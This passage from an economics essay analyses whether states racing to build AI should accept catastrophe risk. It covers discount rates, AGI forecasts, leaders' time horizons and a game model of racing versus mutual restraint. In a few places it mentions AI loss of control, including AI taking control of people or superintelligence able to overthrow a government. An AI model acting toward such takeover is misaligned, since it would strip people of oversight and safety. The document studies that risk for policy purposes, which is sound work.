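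A fuller version treats extinction as a one-time risk when people adopt AI, and compares adoption with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth, and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already rich gain little from having more. Longer lives justify far more risk, because the gain, like the loss, is in years of life. They can also make patience favour taking risks, contrary to the usual assumption. If AI brings unlimited consumption and γ is 2, putting more weight on the future raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2% when AI halves the death rate, but lowers it from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI does nothing for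 health. These figures take account of people not yet born, unlike the 2025 paper's main case.

Jones compares having advanced AI with never having it, but a state considering restraint would usually give up only a few years of AI's benefits. The added risk worth accepting is therefore smaller than the table suggests. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an essay that extends Jones's model, also finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker when the economy can grow from sources other than AI.

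Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, puts two rivals into the simplest version of Jones's model, with γ = 1. A planner acting for everyone would accept a 33% chance of extinction, while a close race leads to a 75% chance. Racing therefore adds 42 percentage points. The draft's numbers are extreme because γ = 1 makes people very tolerant of risk, but its model is one of the few that give analysts the estimate they need of how much risk racing adds.

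### From a cumulative probability to a dated loss

Most estimates give the chance of catastrophe by some year. To discount it, the analyst can convert it into a yearly hazard:

yearly hazard = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

where P is the cumulative probability and n the number of years. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year. Simple division gives 1%, which is close enough here, but it fails for larger risks: a 50% chance over ten years is 6.7% a year, and not 5%. The same formula turns Shulman and Thornley's 17% a century into 1.85% a decade.

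The conversion assumes a constant hazard. When a survey gives several dates, the analyst can instead calculate a hazard for each interval. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for rapid progress give a hazard of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year for the rest of the century.

The 8 points of risk that rapid progress adds by 2100 are spread over the whole period, and half of them fall before the end of 2050. Discounted from the dates when they would fall, they are equivalent to 3.9 points of risk today at a 3% rate, or 2.3 points at 7%. An analyst who treated "by 2100" as "in 2100" would seriously underestimate this risk, getting 0.9 points at 3% and 0.05 at 7%, which are too low by factors of more than four and more than forty.

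As with a constant hazard, discounting from the average date understates the loss when the date is uncertain. If a catastrophe is equally likely to come in year five or year fifty-five, the average date is year thirty. At a 3% discount rate, a loss in year thirty keeps 41% of its value, but the average of the discount factors for years five and fifty-five is 53%. At 7%, the figures are 13% and 37%.

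A rough estimate of the expected loss to the United States assumes that the catastrophe would kill a tenth of Americans, that a life is worth $10 million, and that rapid progress adds the surveyed 8 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. At a 3% discount rate, the loss is worth about $39,000 per person today, or $13 trillion for the country. At 7%, the national total is about $7.4 trillion. Both totals would halve if restraint achieved only half of the move from rapid to slow progress, and would rise tenfold if the catastrophe killed everyone. The totals discount deaths at the same rate as money, which is disputed.

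### When AI will match the best experts

Loss of control becomes more likely once AI can outperform the people supervising it, so forecasts of AGI help estimate when that kind of catastrophe might come. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its panel in April and May. The survey counted a commercial system as AGI only if it outperformed nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it would come before 2039 and a 25% chance that it would come after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

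Those answers may already be out of date. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many people brought their forecasts forward in November, after the evaluation organisation METR reported on how AI is accelerating AI research at Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

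Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other debater, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) doubts that an intelligence explosion should be at the centre of the debate, and cites Ramez Naam's argument that one is not imminent.

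Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are forecasts for different achievements, which partly explains the gap between them. But even Erdil's median is only fourteen years away, and a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is large for a government that plans decades ahead for other threats.

### Whether the losses are still distant

If one system brings both the decisive gain and the danger, the two come at almost the same time. Superintelligence would be such a system for the state that reached it first. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

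If the catastrophe comes at about the same time as the gains, discounting has little effect on the comparison, because it shrinks both equally. In the invented example of two rivals, with gains in year five and a catastrophe in year thirty, the effective stake at a 7% discount rate was −2, which left the states with nothing to cooperate about. If the catastrophe also comes in year five, the stake at the same rate is 114, and a state that races alone loses 57 by doing so. The two states are then back in a coordination game.

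Catastrophe could even come before the gains. In Sytsma's simulations, overwhelming economic dominance took about ten years from the start of the lead in AGI. Loss of control, or a war started by a frightened rival, could come well before that. Discounting would then weaken the case for racing, at least for a state that races to dominate rather than for immediate sales.

By contrast, the expert panel's answers suggest that most of the danger builds up after powerful AI is in use, as more people gain access to it and societies depend on it more. Even assuming rapid progress by 2030, the median expert put only a tenth of the century's risk of an AI catastrophe before the end of that year, and half of it after 2050. Under the same assumption, the experts saw about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That kind of loss would come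 a decade or so after the first gains.

Extinction might also come later than AGI because AI still needs people to run power stations and chip factories. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra argues that AI able to sustain itself without people is nearly imminent, while Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never exist. However, AI that depends on people could still take control of them, so this dependence would delay only extinction.

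Smaller disasters will probably come first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. If that happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would be by 2035. Some panellists expected such disasters to make governments act before anything larger happened. If they are right, the risk of a later catastrophe is lower, and racing now adds less to it.

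The gap between the gains from AI leadership and a later catastrophe has therefore narrowed more clearly for loss of control than for other catastrophes. An analyst should place some of the added probability at the arrival of AGI and spread the rest over later years, instead of choosing a single date for all of it.

### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

Some researchers reject such surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. AI Impacts replies that its result holds across different wordings. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, however, and Shulman and Thornley mention an earlier survey in which machine learning researchers'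 answers changed implausibly with small changes in wording.

No global catastrophe of this kind has happened, so there is no frequency to check forecasts against. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). It accepts that no objective probability is available but still treats the estimates as useful for setting priorities. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that forecasters can use near misses and trends in technology, and that a decision often depends only on whether the risk exceeds some low value.

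Their last point raises the question of how much racing would have to add to the probability of catastrophe. In the invented example with a 3% annual discount rate, a state gives up 40 in year five to avoid some chance of losing 1,000 in year thirty. Mutual restraint is worthwhile for that state if racing adds more than about 8.4 percentage points. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's group of opponents put the total risk at 0.12%, far below that threshold. The concerned experts put it at 20%, so on their estimate restraint is worthwhile only if it would remove at least two-fifths of the risk.

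## Choosing a discount rate: official rates, deaths and leaders' time in office

In the invented example of two rivals, raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% removed their shared interest in restraint. Because the choice of rate can decide the result, it needs a justification. Many economists start from a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey.

### The Ramsey formula

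discount rate = δ + μ × g

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, meaning how much less a person's wellbeing counts merely because it comes later. The rest is the wealth effect, where g is the yearly growth in consumption per person and μ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer (the same quantity as Jones's γ). If people will be richer in thirty years, an extra pound will do less for them than it would for people today, so it counts for less even if their wellbeing counts in full.

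HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, publishes a value for every term. Its *Discounting* (2026) set δ at 0.5%, μ at 1 and g at 2%, which gives 2.5%. The Treasury then added 1% for catastrophic risk, which it labels L, for a total of 3.5%. An independent review it commissioned, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), proposed different values.

| Term | Treasury guidance, February 2026 | Freeman and Groom, June 2026 |
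|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Loss of value as people get richer (μ) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Subtotal | 2.5% | 1.875%, which they round up to 2% |
| Allowance for risk (L) | 1% | 1%, or −0.5% for projects that insure society |
| Discount rate | 3.5% | 3%, or 1.5% for projects that insure society |

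At a μ of 1.25, an extra pound is worth about 2.4 times as much to one person as to another with twice the income. Freeman and Groom chose a growth rate below 2% because 2% was the rate for 1949 to 1999, and British consumption has grown more slowly since. They rounded the subtotal up after comparing it with bond yields, foreign guidelines and their own survey, because they regard the formula as a simplification that shouldn't be taken too literally.

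### Two opposite allowances for catastrophe

Under the Treasury's older reasoning, the danger of a catastrophe raises the discount rate because a disaster may wipe out a project's future benefits. An allowance of 1% a year for this risk removes about a quarter of the value of a benefit thirty years away. According to a UK government policy paper, a high value of this allowance, L, means society should consume more in the near term.

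This reasoning backfires when a policy is meant to prevent the catastrophe, because a more likely catastrophe raises the discount rate and makes prevention seem less valuable. An analyst who uses a hazard rate has already allowed for the chance that the catastrophe happens early, so adding L for the same event counts that risk twice.

Freeman and Groom instead lower the rate to account for the danger of disaster. They subtract 0.5% for rare disasters because people who fear a severe downturn want to save more for it. They keep the 1% allowance for ordinary projects, but their reason is that a road or a railway brings the most benefit when the economy is doing well and people need the money least. A pandemic programme brings the most benefit when society is in trouble, so they recommend a rate of only 1.5% for it and for counter-terrorism that averts the largest attacks. At that rate, a benefit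 thirty years away keeps 64% of its value, compared with 41% at 3%.

An agreement that averted an AI catastrophe would seem to qualify. This adjustment is based on how badly off people would be when the protection mattered, so it does not repeat the mistake of changing the rate because a catastrophe is improbable. But this creates a difficulty, because a catastrophe that followed an AI boom would strike a society much richer than today's. For projects large enough to change economic growth, which surely include AI policy, Freeman and Groom recommend that governments work out the effects on welfare directly instead of applying a standard rate.

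### The rates now in force

The United States has two official discount rates for judging regulations, 3% and 7%. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that the 3% rate relates to consumption and the 7% rate to investment. The 3% rate comes from the return savers got on long-term government bonds, and the 7% rate from the average pre-tax return on private capital. Both have been in Circular A-4, the government's guide to regulatory analysis, since 2003, although the 7% rate dates from 1992.

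In 2023, the Biden administration replaced the 3% and 7% rates with a single rate of 2%, after first proposing 1.7%, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-4 in 2025 and restored the old one. Agencies must again calculate with both 3% and 7%, as *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* confirms. That document comes from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, also restored the 1992 version of Circular A-94, the companion guide for public spending, which has a 7% base rate.

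The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes a third set of American rates for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building. It updates them every year, most recently in March 2026. OMB (2026) states that these rates do not apply to regulatory analysis or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

Having two official rates gives analysts a lot of choice. OIRA notes that the benefits of a single regulation never come substantially before the costs, so the higher rate always makes regulating look less worthwhile. The same is true of restraint in AI. An American study that reports only the 7% result makes restraint look worse than official practice requires, and one that reports only the 3% result makes it look better.

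Britain cut its discount rate from 3.5% to 3% this autumn. Parashuraman reported the Treasury's plan for Reuters in September, and the chancellor confirmed the cut in the Budget. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Readers would need to check that the 1.5% rate for insurance projects was among those accepted before calling it official policy.

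The usual figure for China is 8%, from a 2006 manual on construction projects by the national planning commission and the construction ministry. Planners could use a rate as low as 6% when a project's benefits lay far in the future. The Chinese economy was then growing by around 10% a year, and fast growth justifies a high rate in the Ramsey formula, so the 8% figure does not show that Chinese officials are impatient. Growth has slowed greatly since, so the same reasoning would now give a lower rate.

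| Annual rate | Origin | Weight after 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Proposed British rate for insurance projects | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 2% | US rate of 2023, since revoked | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 3% | Lower US rate and standard British rate | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 7% | Higher US rate | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 8% | Chinese manual of 2006 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

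If a catastrophe would come ten years after the gains from leading, discounting at 2% to 7% a year reduces the present value of the loss by about a fifth to a half. Even the Chinese rate leaves 46% of it. Official discount rates alone therefore cannot explain why a government would be indifferent to such a catastrophe. The government must also think the catastrophe very unlikely, doubt that restraint would prevent it, or care less about later years than its official rate implies. The choice of rate matters far more over thirty years.

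### Should later wellbeing count for less?

Ramsey thought that δ should be zero, and called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". The philosopher Derek Parfit compared such discounting to caring less about an act's effects for every yard between the agent and the victim, which nobody defends. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change set δ at 0.1%, and only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out.

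One objection to a zero rate is that it would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. If each sacrifice benefited endless later generations, and all of them counted equally, the present generation might have to save most of what it earns. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen offers another reason for a positive rate: under common morality, people may favour their relatives, and each successive generation is less closely related to the present one.

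Neither objection has much force when the catastrophe is ten years away. Most of the people it would harm are alive now and would also enjoy the gains from leading. The dispute also makes little numerical difference. A δ of 0.5% reduces the present value of a loss ten years away by about 5%, and of one thirty years away by 14%. Most of a 3% or 7% rate comes from the other terms.

### The case for market rates

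William Nordhaus and other critics of Stern answer that governments should base the discount rate on what money can earn elsewhere. If private investment returns 7% a year, $100 spent on safety today could instead have grown to $197 in ten years. A government that accepts a lower return on safety leaves its citizens poorer than they could have been, and they might have preferred the money.

The argument is good when applied to roads and power stations, but it doesn't establish a rate as high as 7%. That figure is an average return on risky investments, which includes the extra return investors demand for bearing risk. Safe investments return much less. Freeman and Groom report that in June 2026, inflation-protected British government bonds yielded 1.7% at ten years' maturity and 2.2% at thirty. They estimate that market evidence would justify adding 1.9 percentage points for the risk of an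 average public project, for a total of about 4%. At 4%, a loss ten years away keeps 68% of its weight.

Using market rates also means assuming that money can make up for the loss. If a country invests its money well instead of building a flood barrier, it can use the proceeds to rebuild the town after a flood. But it cannot compensate people killed in a catastrophe, and after extinction nobody would be left to use the proceeds.

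Using market rates for AI raises another problem. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that real interest rates should rise if investors come to expect either explosive growth or human extinction, because in both cases people have less reason to save. A government that adopted a market rate raised by fear of extinction would then give less weight to preventing extinction. The Treasury's L creates the same problem, except that here investors would set the allowance.

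### Weitzman and declining rates

Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that uncertainty about the right rate is a reason to use lower rates for more distant years. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. As with an uncertain date, the analyst should average the discount factors rather than the rates, whose average is 4%. After a hundred years, the discount factor is 0.37 at 1% and about 0.001 at 7%. The average is 0.185, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%. The 7% case adds almost nothing to the average because the distant future hardly matters at that rate.

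The same calculation gives an equivalent rate of 3.5% for a loss ten years away and 2.8% for one thirty years away. In 2001 Weitzman turned the idea into a schedule, using the preferred rates of more than 2,000 economists he had surveyed. The schedule starts at 4% for the first five years and falls in steps to 1% after year 75.

The argument works only if the unknown rate persists. If high and low rates alternate from year to year, they largely cancel out. Freeman and Groom tested this on British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that the ordinary ups and downs persist too little to matter. The possibility that growth shifts into a different long-term pattern does lower the rate, and it justifies a fall of 0.75 percentage points over a century. For standard projects, they propose a rate of 3% for the first thirty years and 2.5% for the next forty-five. A loss fifty years away is then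 counted at 25% of its full value, compared with 23% at a constant 3%.

Declining discount rates make little difference to the present value of an AI catastrophe expected within a few decades. They could matter more if AI made long-term growth more uncertain, so that it might stay near 1.5% a year or jump to 10% and remain there. By Weitzman's reasoning, the slow-growth case, with its low discount rate, would then dominate the average discount factor, even if fast growth were more likely.

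### Why deaths differ from lost consumption

The wealth effect makes sense for money because richer people gain less from an extra pound, but they do not necessarily gain less from an extra year of life. The Treasury's February guidance therefore left the wealth effect out for health and life, and discounted them at 1.5% instead of 3.5%. A death thirty years away then has a weight of 0.64, while a financial loss at the same date has a weight of 0.36.

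Freeman and Groom want to drop the separate rate, but they do not want deaths to count for less. They would convert deaths into money using the value for the year they occur, then apply the standard rate. As people get richer, they are willing to pay more to avoid a risk of dying. If that amount rises by 2% a year, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

It is a mistake to discount deaths at the full rate while keeping the value of a life fixed. If a life is valued at $10 million today and that value stays fixed, preventing one death in thirty years is worth $4.1 million now at a 3% discount rate. If the value grows by 2% a year, it will be $18.1 million by then, and preventing that death is worth $7.5 million now. The previous section's rough estimate of a $13 trillion expected loss to the United States used a fixed value. With 2% growth, the estimate is about $20 trillion.

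Extinction raises a separate difficulty because it is irreversible, and standard discounting does not account for whether an outcome can be reversed. Freeman and Groom, writing about the environment, say that extinction and lock-in call for "real options" methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open. Developing AI slowly has some of this value, because a state can still speed up later but cannot go back once it has lost control of its AI.

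### What rapid growth does to the calculation

AI-driven growth would raise the discount rate on money. If consumption grew by 10% a year, with δ at 0.5% and μ at 1.25, the Ramsey formula would give a rate of 13%. A financial loss ten years away would then count for only 29% as much as the same loss today. That is reasonable for money, because losing a sum that is large today would matter little to a society that rich.

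The same growth would also raise what people would pay to stay alive. If the value of a life kept pace with incomes, its 10% annual growth would almost cancel the higher discount rate, and the weight of a death would fall by less than 3% a year.

In the invented example, a state that chooses mutual restraint gives up 40 in year five and avoids a 20% chance of losing 1,000 in year thirty. If everything is discounted at 13% a year, its effective stake is −17. If the 1,000 consists of deaths, valued at today's incomes, and their value grows by 10% a year, the forgone gain is still worth about 22 today, but the avoided loss is worth 89, so the stake is +68. An analyst who assumes explosive growth and applies the resulting rate to everything gives the catastrophe very little weight, because this method treats lives as a consumer good.

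Average consumption growth may also be a poor guide to how most people fare. If AI's owners collected nearly all the gains, the typical citizen's consumption might hardly grow, and the wealth effect for that citizen would be close to zero. Some citizens might become poorer, which would push the appropriate rate below today's.

### Leaders' time in office

Official rates describe how civil servants should weigh the future, but the person who decides whether to race may have a much shorter horizon. Suppose a leader has a 20% chance of leaving office each year. That means about five years in power on average, and an 11% chance of still being there in ten years. If the leader doesn't care what happens afterwards, a loss ten years away has a weight of 0.11 × 0.74 (the ordinary ten-year discount factor), or about 0.08. This amounts to discounting at almost 29% a year, far more than any official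 rate.

The assumption is extreme. A former leader can still die in a catastrophe, and so can the leader's children. Leaders also care about their party and their place in history. The calculation can allow for this with one more number, w, the weight a leader gives to events after leaving office compared with events before:

leader's weight = discount factor × (chance of still being in office + w × chance of having left)

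If w is 0.1, the weight on a loss ten years away rises from 0.08 to 0.15. If w is 0.5, the weight is 0.41, which is close to what the Chinese rate gives.

Leaders with short horizons also put less value on late gains. In the invented example, a leader with a 20% chance of leaving office each year has a 33% chance of still being there when the gains arrive in year five, and almost no chance in year thirty. Even so, at a 3% discount rate, mutual restraint is in this leader's interest if w, the weight given to years after office, is above about 0.19. A leader who gives those years a fifth of the normal weight would therefore want an agreement, but one who gives them a tenth would not. Neither should value lasting dominance in year fifteen very much, so a short-sighted leader is more likely to race for early sales and prestige than for domination.

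Nobody has measured w directly, but there is evidence that it is neither zero nor one. Timothy Besley and Anne Case compared American governors from 1950 to 1986 who could run again with those barred by term limits. Taxes and spending changed when a Democratic governor could not run again, so the prospect of another term affects decisions. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs shows that governments have sometimes accepted early costs to make pensions financially sound for decades. They were more willing to do so when they felt safe at the next election.

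Britain's new discount rate is also a small piece of evidence that governments care about what happens after their leaders have left office. Parashuraman reports that the Treasury wanted to give more weight to benefits that take years to arrive, many of which would come after the present ministers had left. But ministers can announce a new railway or hospital at once and take credit for it, which they cannot do when a catastrophe does not happen.

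A constant 20% chance is only a rough fit where terms have fixed lengths, and the American and Chinese political calendars differ. Where the actual dates are known, the analyst should use them instead.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Elected leaders would have more reason to prevent distant disasters if voters rewarded them for it. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether voters do in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). For the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they compared changes in each American county's vote for the president's party with federal disaster spending there. They separated spending on relief after a flood or storm from spending on preparedness beforehand.

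Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending but not for preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million on preparedness, as one would expect if politicians spend where it wins votes.

Ordinary discounting cannot explain this neglect. Even if all $15 arrived thirty years later, it would be worth about $2 at a 7% rate, twice the cost. The likelier explanation is that relief is visible and its recipients know whom to thank. Voters may also have a decent reason to withhold credit for prevention, because when no disaster happens they cannot easily tell whether the measures were useful or wasteful.

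Voters' gratitude for disaster relief does not last long either. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the governing party's vote share in the affected areas by about 7 percentage points that year. A quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none in 2009.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because Healy and Malhotra studied local projects that few voters had heard of, while a treaty to slow AI would be national news. On the other hand, voters may reward restraint even less than preparedness, since preparedness only costs money, while restraint would also mean giving up products and growth that voters might notice missing.

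But voters' concern for the future can change. For *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* (2024), Agneman, Henriks and colleagues surveyed 1,615 adults in Sweden. They told a randomly chosen half how many descendants each could expect over the next 250 years, and asked them to divide imaginary resources between people living today and in 2100, 2300 and 2500. These respondents then gave costly climate policies about 0.4 points more support, on a ten-point scale, than those who saw the policies first. The effect is modest, and the researchers measured it within minutes.

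### Do autocrats look further ahead?

A ruler who faces no elections might seem more likely to care about a distant catastrophe. In Mancur Olson's classic version of this argument, a bandit who passes through a village once takes everything, while one who settles and expects to rule for years leaves the villagers enough to invest, because he can tax them later. In the formula above, a ruler with a 5% yearly chance of losing power gives a loss ten years away a weight of 0.45, even if w is zero.

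In 1996, Christopher Clague, Philip Keefer, Stephen Knack and Olson looked for this pattern in data from many countries. They found that property and contract rights tend to be more secure the longer an autocrat has been in power. The result fits the argument, though causation may partly run the other way, since rulers who protect property may face fewer revolts. In democracies, the security of these rights increased with the age of the democratic system instead. Institutions can thus lengthen a country's time horizon even when its leaders change.

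Autocrats who rule for a long time also could not be sure in advance that they would. Dictators who lose power are much more likely than democratic leaders who lose power to end up in exile, in prison or dead. A dictator who fears a coup has strong reason to put surviving the next year ahead of a danger ten years away, and might race for AI leadership to satisfy the army. Policy also depends more on the individual leader in autocracies. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared economic growth before and after leaders died in office of natural causes or in accidents, and found that these deaths changed growth mainly in autocracies. Regime type alone is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead a leader looks, and the leader's security in office is a better one.

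### Present bias

A government may also care about the distant future and still never act if it has a present bias. With ordinary discounting, a one-year delay matters as much between years ten and eleven as between today and next year. Present bias further reduces the weight of everything after the present by the same proportion. Economists model this by multiplying all later gains and losses by a factor β, which equals 1 when there is no present bias.

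A government with present bias therefore keeps putting off restraint, as another invented example shows. A state loses 40 in the year it begins restraint, each year of delay adds 10 to the expected loss from catastrophe, and never starting adds 200. If we ignore ordinary discounting, a government without present bias compares 40 now with 50 next year and starts now. A government with a β of 0.5 compares 40 now with half of 50, which is 25, and decides to start next year. It does intend to start then, because never starting looks much worse, at 100. But next year it faces the same comparison and delays again. In this example, any government with a β below 0.8 would keep postponing.

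Agneman and colleagues found signs of present bias among their Swedish respondents. They gave the present generation a disproportionate share of the resources, and a formula with present bias fitted their answers slightly better than ordinary discounting did. The respondents were dividing imaginary resources over centuries, so their answers are weak evidence of how a cabinet treats the next ten years.

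Governments can be present-biased even if no individual member is. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv have shown that when people with different but constant discount rates decide together by adding up their preferences, the group behaves as if it were present-biased. The impatient members have the most influence over choices about the near future, and the patient ones over choices about the distant future. Changes of government have a similar effect, because the party in office controls this year's spending but may not control spending later.

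Repeated postponement is therefore more informative than any stated discount rate. A high rate gives a government a reason not to restrain AI at all, but it doesn't explain why a government would announce restraint for next year and then do the same a year later, when neither the drawbacks of restraint nor the dangers of AI have changed. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the tools to slow down later, which may be sensible if nobody can yet verify a slowdown. Such a plan differs from postponement only if governments agree in advance on what would trigger the slowdown and make it hard to back out.

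## Testing whether a delayed catastrophe still makes restraint worthwhile

An analyst who has a gain, a loss, two dates and a discount rate can use a simple model to identify which game two rivals are in. Abraham and colleagues' model is convenient because it needs only four numbers. It has no delay between AGI and the catastrophe, so the delay added below extends their model.

### The four numbers

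Two identical states choose once, at the same time, between racing and restraint. One of them will build AGI first and receive A. The other receives B, since it still gains from adopting the technology. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the restrained state comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If one or both race, each state loses c, the harm from catastrophe.

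| Payoff to a state | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| It races | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Racing against a restrained rival raises a state's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The temptation to race is the value of that gain, (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the temptation is larger than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller. Only the difference between A and B matters, so AI that made both states richer by the same amount would not change either state's choice.

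Abraham and colleagues define A and B as present values, but in their model the harm from a catastrophe, c, occurs when AGI arrives. An analyst can add a delay by multiplying c by the discount factor for the years between AGI and the catastrophe. The wait for AGI doesn't affect the comparison, because it reduces the temptation and the harm by the same proportion.

### A ten-year delay

Suppose A − B is 60, x is 0.3, and racing adds 2 percentage points to the chance of losing 1,000. The temptation is then 0.2 × 60 = 12, and c is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. If the catastrophe comes ten years after AGI, c falls to 14.9 at a 3% discount rate, which is still above the temptation, and to 10.2 at 7%, which is below it.

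| Payoff compared with mutual restraint | No delay | Ten years at 3% | Ten years at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | −8 | −2.9 | +1.8 |
| Both race | −20 | −14.9 | −10.2 |
| It holds back alone | −32 | −26.9 | −22.2 |
| Situation | Coordination game | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |

The game changes when the discounted catastrophe cost falls to 12:

years until the switch = ln(c / temptation) / ln(1 + i)

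Here i is the discount rate. The switch comes after about 17 years at 3% and 7.5 years at 7%. Doubling c, or halving the temptation, adds about 23 years at 3% and 10 years at 7%. Errors in the inputs can therefore matter more than the choice of discount rate.

| Change to the example | Temptation | c before discounting | Switch at 3% | Switch at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 20 | 17 years | 7.5 years |
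| Slower state wins 40% of the time | 6 | 20 | 41 years | 18 years |
| Slower state wins 10% of the time | 24 | 20 | Dilemma from the start | Dilemma from the start |
| Racing adds 1 point of risk | 12 | 10 | Dilemma from the start | Dilemma from the start |
| Racing adds 8 points of risk | 12 | 80 | 64 years | 28 years |

The expert panel's risk estimates for 2100 are eight percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. If racing adds that much risk, delaying the catastrophe by ten or twenty years does not produce a dilemma at either official US discount rate.

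Near the point where the game switches between coordination and dilemma, small choices of method decide the result. If the 1,000 consists of deaths, and the value of a life rises by 2% a year, then ten years of discounting at 7% leaves c at 12.4, and the game is still a coordination game. If the catastrophe instead has a constant hazard and comes after ten years on average, discounting at 7% gives a c of 11.9, which is just low enough for a dilemma. An analyst whose two numbers are this close should report that they cannot tell from the model which game it is.

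### From trust to enforcement

Delaying the catastrophe weakens the case for restraint well before the game stops being a coordination game. In a coordination game, a state should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. In this model, the probability that the rival holds back must exceed the temptation divided by the catastrophe cost. With no delay, that threshold is 12/20, or 60%. At a 3% discount rate, it rises to 70% if the catastrophe comes five years after AGI and 81% if it comes ten years after. By year seventeen, a state should not hold back even if it is certain that its rival will.

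Up to that point, each state mainly needs reassurance, so Abraham and colleagues stress verification, which lets a state show that it is keeping its word. Beyond it, a state would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint, so an agreement also needs penalties. With a ten-year delay and a 7% discount rate, the temptation exceeds the catastrophe cost by 1.8, so a penalty slightly above 1.8 that was sure to be imposed would restore the coordination game. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be about 3.7. These are present values, so a penalty imposed years later would have to be larger.

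If detection is certain, the penalty never has to exceed 12 in present value, however distant the catastrophe, because a state that breaks the agreement gains only the temptation.

The two states would also still want such an agreement. Each is equally likely to receive A or B whether both show restraint or both race, but if both race, each also loses c. Each state's effective stake is therefore the discounted value of c, which is positive at any positive discount factor. In this symmetric model, discounting can make enforcement necessary, but both states would still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

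A long delay can make states' interest in cooperating very small. If the catastrophe comes fifty years after AGI, each state's stake in cooperating is 0.7 at a 7% discount rate. Both would sign a treaty if running it didn't reduce their payoffs, but if inspections reduced each state's payoff by 1, the treaty would leave both worse off than racing.

### When racing brings AI sooner

The shared interest in restraint lasts only because Abraham and colleagues' model assumes that racing affects who builds AGI first but not when it arrives, even though in practice the purpose of racing is to get there sooner. Under this assumption, a mutual race adds risk and brings no benefits.

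Suppose A is 130 and B is 70, so the difference is still 60 and the average is 100. AGI now arrives three years earlier if either or both states race, and any catastrophe comes ten years after that earlier date. Under mutual restraint, each state waits three more years for an expected 100, which is worth 91.5 at a 3% discount rate and 81.6 at 7%.

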